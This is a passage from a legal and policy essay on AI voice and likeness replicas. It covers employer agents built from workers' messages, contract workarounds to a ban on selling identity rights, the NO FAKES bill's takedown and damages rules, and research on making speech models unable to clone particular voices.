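The power to revoke would not help Ruth. In her job she was the agent and the publisher was the principal. The imitation also acts for the publisher, so it has no authority from her that she could revoke. The publisher usually owns the copyright in what she wrote at work, and American replica laws generally don't cover writing style. European data law gives her a stronger argument because the messages identify her, but the publisher would reply that it has a legitimate interest in its own business records.

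The publisher has a reasonable case for keeping some of this. Workers leave behind manuals, files and colleagues they have trained, and nobody expects a company to forget what it promised a narrator last year. American trade-secret law traditionally lets the employer keep its confidential information and the departing worker keep her general skill and experience. An agent built from her messages complicates this division because it also gives the publisher an imitation of her skill. She can still use that skill elsewhere, so she is much better off than under a lifetime ban on competing, but her next employer may find that the old one offers something similar for less.

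The clearest wrong would be to keep Ruth's name on the agent after she leaves. If it signs its emails "Ruth", narrators who trust her will think she is still there and approves of what it offers them. The publisher should have to remove her name, voice and picture on the day she leaves, and nothing she signed as an employee should change that. She could still license them afterwards, when she no longer depends on the publisher for her wages. SAG-AFTRA's film contract has a similar rule about timing, which bars studios from demanding consent to later projects as a condition of hiring.

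An anonymous agent that only predicts Ruth's choices is harder to regulate. It would be difficult to ban one without also banning ordinary record-keeping, since a good handbook might contain many of the same judgments. But Ruth chooses what to put in a handbook, whereas her messages reveal habits she may never have noticed. Employers should at least tell workers before using their messages to build such an agent, and should leave out private ones. A union could also bargain for payment.

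The conflict can run in the opposite direction if Ruth brings her own AI agent to the job. After five years, the agent's memory will contain the publisher's unannounced titles and other narrators' fees. She will want to take that memory to her next employer, and the publisher will want to erase it. Each has a good claim to part of it. The sensible solution is to keep a separate work memory from her first day, because otherwise someone will have to sort through five years of records when she leaves.

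## Could an inalienable right be enforced?

A ban on selling identity rights is partly self-enforcing, because a company that wants to hold Ruth Calder to a sale needs a court's help, and the court can refuse. Lawyers would try to use other contracts to get the same result as a sale, but legislators could block most of these methods. It is much harder to stop people from using copies of a voice without permission. That problem affects any replica right, whether or not its owner can sell it.

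### Rebuilding a sale from lawful contracts

Offer (a), the permanent assignment, gives the audio company the lifelong power to use Ruth's replica and to stop everyone else, including Ruth, from using it. A company that can't buy those powers in one contract may be able to collect them in other ways.

| Method | How it recreates a sale | Rule that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Back-to-back exclusive licences | Ruth signs several ten-year terms on one day | She can renew only in the last year of a term, and owes nothing if she refuses |
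| Exclusivity in a side contract | She can't license competitors even after the licence ends | Exclusivity ends with the licence, wherever the parties wrote it down |
| Ruth's own company | A buyer takes over the company that holds her licence | The licence ends when she loses control of the company, unless she signs again |
| Employment terms | The employer keeps using her replica after she leaves | The licence ends with the job, except for finished work |
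| Copyright in recordings | The owner edits old recordings into new speech | Copyright gives no power to make her say something new |
| Ownership of the likeness model | The company keeps the means to clone her | The company must delete the model when the licence ends |

A rule about renewal dates is not enough if Ruth can't afford to refuse. Suppose the company pays her $50,000 at the start, calls it a loan, and promises to forgive the debt if she renews twice. After ten years she is free to leave, but she would have to repay the $50,000. So the rule also has to cancel any payment she would owe for refusing to renew.

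The NO FAKES bill leaves room for the side contract because, under the U.S. Senate substitute, the expiry of a ten-year licence "shall not affect the remainder of the license or related contract". A company could therefore put a lifelong promise not to license competitors into Ruth's recording contract. After ten years the company could make no new audiobooks with her clone, but neither could anyone else. If she also promised never to sue the company, and a court didn't treat that promise as a licence, the company would have both powers that the ban on assignment is supposed to deny it.

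Many performers work through a company they own. Ruth could give her company a ten-year exclusive licence and then sell all its shares to the audio company. The bill already lets a licence pass to a new owner, but even if Congress forbade that, her company would still be the licensee after the shares were sold. Khaby Lame's deal with Rich Sparkle took this form.

The bill gives employees little protection. If a worker signs a ten-year licence on her first day and resigns after a year, the licence still has nine years to run. The bill caps licences at ten years, but a collective agreement that deals with replicas removes the cap. American labour law forbids employers to run their own unions, so a sham agreement would be risky, but a genuine union could still trade long licences for higher wages. SAG-AFTRA has mostly negotiated stricter terms than the bill would impose, but a union with less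 experience of replicas might not.

Legislators can't list every method of evasion, so a court could also have a general power to ignore the labels in a contract and ask whether the person will regain full control within ten years. This would make some honest deals less certain, but a company that wants certainty can use a short, plain licence.

### Copyright in the recordings and the model

A company that owns copyright in a performance may claim some control over the performer's identity without having bought rights to it. *Wendt v. Host* went against such a company, but in 2006 the same federal appeals court ruled against the singer Debra Laws. The owner of one of her recordings had licensed a sample of her voice for a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws argued that this violated her identity rights under California law, but the court held that federal copyright law displaced her claim.

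A federal replica right would not have that weakness, because one federal law doesn't automatically displace another. But the bill's exclusion for authorised sampling and remixing gives copyright owners a similar advantage. The exclusion makes sense for a dance remix, but less for a publisher with forty hours of Ruth's narration, which probably contain most common English words. An editor could splice those words into an advertisement she never read, and the publisher would call the result a sample. Congress should limit the exclusion to edits that don't make a person appear to say something new. The Beijing court made a similar distinction in Yin's case.

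Owning the likeness model gives a company less power over Ruth than it might seem. She can't force the company to share the embedding, but another developer can make a new one from a few seconds of audio. Because a new embedding is so easy to make, deleting the old one protects her only if the company is also unable or unwilling to make another.

### Why a voice stays in the model

When a licence ends, a company can delete Ruth's recordings, her embedding and any version of its model that it adapted to her voice. A contract can require this and let an auditor check. Regulators can require it too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

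Enforcement is harder against a general speech model that learned from thousands of people, including Ruth, because it contains no separate file of her voice to delete. Retraining the model from scratch without her recordings is expensive and barely works. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing ten speakers from the training data of the speech model VoiceBox. The new model could still copy those speakers from a short clip, because it had learned how to imitate voices in general.

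They then tried machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or ability. Their method works in three steps:

1. The original model reads a text without any voice clip to copy, so it produces an arbitrary voice.
2. The developers train a second model to produce that arbitrary voice whenever it receives a clip of a blocked speaker.
3. They keep training the second model to copy everyone else accurately.

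The method worked very well on VoiceBox. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) rebuilt it on another model, F5-TTS, and got much weaker results. The training took 430 hours on two graphics processors and made the model noticeably worse at copying the voices of people who had not asked to be blocked.

Their own method needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity for a blocked speaker with the average for 30 other people, and subtracts much of the difference as the model generates speech. The software does this only for blocked speakers, so nobody else's results change.

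In the table, a higher score means the synthetic voice is closer to the real one. The two models had different test speakers, so scores are comparable only within each model.

| Model and method | Blocked speakers, before and after | Other speakers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, retrained without the speakers | 0.708, 0.687 | 0.649, 0.643 |
| VoiceBox, unlearning | 0.708, 0.169 | 0.649, 0.631 |
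| F5-TTS, the same unlearning method | 0.657, 0.510 | 0.678, 0.549 |
| F5-TTS, blocking during generation | 0.657, 0.477 | 0.678, 0.678 |

A score of 0.169 is about what two different people would get. A score of 0.477 means the block only partly worked, although Lee and colleagues got a similar result for people whose voices were not in the model's training data. That matters because most people who ask for a block will not be in the training data either.

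To block imitations of Ruth's voice during generation, the company has to keep a sample or an embedding of her voice so that it can recognise them. A deletion rule should allow this, but only for blocking.

The number of blocked people is a bigger obstacle. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) retrained a third model to block 1, 15 or 100 speakers from its training data. They scored how well each method separated blocked speakers from everyone else, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The best retraining method scored 0.95 for one speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. With many blocked speakers, pushing the output away from one tended to push it towards another. They tested only one model, without human listeners or anyone trying to undo the block, but the trend is discouraging because SAG-AFTRA alone has far more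 than 100 members.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tried a simple filter that compared each clip with the blocked voices and substituted a different voice for any match. At its standard setting, the filter was useless because it treated ordinary speakers much like blocked ones. When the researchers supplied each speaker's identity, it scored 0.91 even with 100 blocked speakers. A service that reliably checks whose voice a customer is uploading may therefore protect people better than one that tries to make its model unable to imitate them.

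### Copies that nobody can recall

A filter works only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Once the developer publishes the model itself, anyone with a copy can remove the filter. Unlearning is more durable because it changes the model, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released a text-to-speech system that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech. Eleven days later it removed the code because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the system in ways the company had not intended. By then others had copies. One version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, includes a note thanking another user for an earlier re-upload. A larger version, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, was still online in August 2026, with instructions for cloning a voice from a reference clip. Its terms forbid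 impersonation without recorded consent, but Hugging Face can't monitor what people do with the model on their own computers.

If Ruth licenses her voice to a company that publishes a likeness model of her, ending the licence will do little to stop people who already have copies from using them. Her contract should forbid publication from the start, and a statute could make that prohibition the default.

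### Do cloning services check consent?

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. The testers cloned a colleague's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to declare that they had the right to do so, by ticking a box or similar, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that none of the four had a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent.

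Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better. Descript required a recording of someone reading a consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get around this. Someone might be able to defeat a check that relies on sound alone by using one service's voice clone to read another service's statement.

The test covered only six companies, and some may have improved their checks in the almost two years since. But the federal bill would not require them to. It bans cloning products only if they are aimed at specific people, so a general service with a tick-box would usually not be liable. Ruth would have to pursue whoever published the clone.

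### Getting a replica taken down

Suppose a stranger posts an advertisement in Ruth's cloned voice on a video site. Under the U.S. Senate substitute, this would happen:

1. The site must already have registered an agent to receive complaints. Search engines and cloud storage services can choose whether to register.
2. Ruth sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the clip and its location. She states that she believes in good faith that it is an unauthorised replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
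3. The site removes the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours.
4. The site makes a digital fingerprint of the clip, a code that identifies that particular file or recording, and removes matching copies that people upload later.
5. The site tells Ruth and the uploader what it has done.
6. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the clip is lawful. If the site decides to restore the clip, it must wait at least 14 days, and it must take the clip down again if Ruth sues.
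7. If Ruth doesn't know who the uploader is, she can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the site to identify him. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order.

Fingerprint matching helps catch reposts of the same clip, but it won't catch a new advertisement in the same cloned voice. The bill imposes no general duty on sites to look for replicas, so Ruth would have to send a notice for each new advertisement.

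A site that follows these steps avoids liability. Anyone else is liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Ruth can claim her losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed amount if that is higher:

| Defendant | Fixed amount |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
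| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not try | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

A court can add punitive damages if the defendant acted deliberately. It can also order the defendant to stop.

Companies can use this system despite the ban on assignment. An exclusive licensee can send notices, and so can a publisher with only an exclusive contract for Ruth's recordings. The publisher could have an unauthorised fan tribute removed even if Ruth enjoyed it. Giving the performer a veto over such notices would fix this.

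### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the NO FAKES Act would give people a "heckler's veto" over lawful speech. A politician could report a satirical clip, and the site would delete it because keeping it might be expensive. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), makes the same argument about an earlier version of the bill. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), several organisations warned that the bill endangered non-commercial speech.

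The bill's supporters reply that it protects speech. MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) lists the exceptions for news and parody, the counter-notice, and a single national rule that should reduce litigation. *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, from Representative Salazar's office, also says the bill would preserve First Amendment protections.

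The exceptions are broadly worded, but the procedure favours the person who complains. Ruth can sign her notice electronically, while the uploader has to sign his counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, give his address and agree to let an American court hear the case. Even then, the site can leave the clip down. A site that wrongly but reasonably believes a clip is not a replica owes only actual damages, but it gets no such protection for a reasonable belief that the clip is satire. EFF is right about that gap, and Congress could close it by adding one sentence.

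Other objections go too far, at least against the substitute:

- EFF warns that a site that guesses wrong could owe $750,000 per work. That maximum applies to sites that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules. A site that had a working system and misjudged one parody should owe $25,000.
- EFF expects filters that look for anything that might be a replica. The bill requires sites to match only particular material that someone has already reported, though a nervous site might do more.
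- FIRE imagines a teacher who owes thousands of dollars for showing her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan. The substitute exempts accredited non-profit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose.

FIRE's concern about documentaries is stronger. A film-maker who recreates a dead politician's voice to fill a gap in the archive loses the exception if viewers would take the result for a real recording. Under the bill, a label disclosing the use of AI is not a defence in itself, though a clear one might help show that nobody was misled.

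Senator Ted Cruz also cited free speech when he blocked the bill. Raw Story described the clash as part of a long-running rift between him and Senator Blackburn over AI regulation, so he may have had other reasons.

These objections apply to a strong replica right whether or not Ruth can sell it. A site would face the same notices and damages either way. Narrower remedies or wider exceptions would answer these objections.

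Only one of the critics' complaints concerns inalienability, and it supports a stricter rule. EFF says the new right "can easily be signed away" and expects studios and record labels to demand that people give it up. A letter EFF signed in June 2026 gives the example of a background actor who signs a release on set and loses control of his face for years. The complaint is fair about ten-year licences, though wrong about outright sale. EFF would solve the problem with a privacy law rather than a better-protected property right.

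A ban on sale should even reduce the threat to speech a little. If companies could buy replica rights, one of them might collect thousands and send automated notices for them all. But the ban would make licensing harder for film-makers who want to use many people's replicas, because they would have to ask each person instead of buying permission from a single owner.

### Suing when nobody knows your name

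The fixed amounts matter most to people who can't prove that a replica cost them much money. But those amounts may not make a lawsuit worthwhile. Suppose Ruth has a 70% chance of winning, her legal fees would be $60,000, and the defendant can afford to pay. The bill makes a losing defendant pay her reasonable fees, and if she loses, she normally pays only her own.

For one clip by an individual, her expected result is a loss:

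0.7 × $5,000 − 0.3 × $60,000 = −$14,500

If a company publishes ten audiobooks in her cloned voice, she can expect a substantial gain:

0.7 × $250,000 − 0.3 × $60,000 = $157,000

A lawyer might take the second case for a share of the award, but the first would not be worth bringing. For most private people, the free takedown notice will therefore matter more than the right to sue. Congress could help by opening the Copyright Claims Board, which hears copyright disputes worth up to $30,000, to replica claims, but defendants can opt out of that board.

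Unknown people also face a defence that stars don't. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance if the real person has no public recognition or her voice has no commercial value. This protects a developer whose invented voice happens to sound like a schoolteacher. But a dishonest developer can also claim coincidence, and the teacher may need the developer's training records to disprove it.

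A ban on assignment could make suing harder if courts read it too broadly. Ruth should still be able to let her union sue for her, or give a litigation funder a share of the damages, because neither arrangement gives anyone else control over what her replica says.

### Uploaders and buyers abroad

The takedown procedure works against a foreign uploader as long as he uses a site that obeys American law. To contest the removal, he has to accept the authority of an American court, and many uploaders will give up at that point. Getting money from him is much harder. Ruth would need a judgment from an American court with power over him, and then a court in his own country willing to enforce it. If the site is also abroad and ignores her notice, she can ask a search engine to remove the link, but under the bill the search engine has to act only if it has registered an agent.

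When the buyer is in another country, a ban on sale is easier to use as a defence against the buyer's lawsuit than as a way to stop the buyer. Suppose Ruth assigns the worldwide rights to her voice to a foreign company under a law that permits it. If the company sues her in the United States for cloning her own voice, an American judge could refuse to enforce the contract. But the company could still sell her audiobooks in countries that recognise the sale, and she would have to challenge it in each of them.

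One solution is for every country to apply the law of the place where the person lives. China's conflict-of-laws statute already does this for the content of personality rights. But that rule protects people only as well as the law where they live does. A Chinese court that applied it to someone living in Tennessee might have to recognise a sale that Chinese law would forbid.
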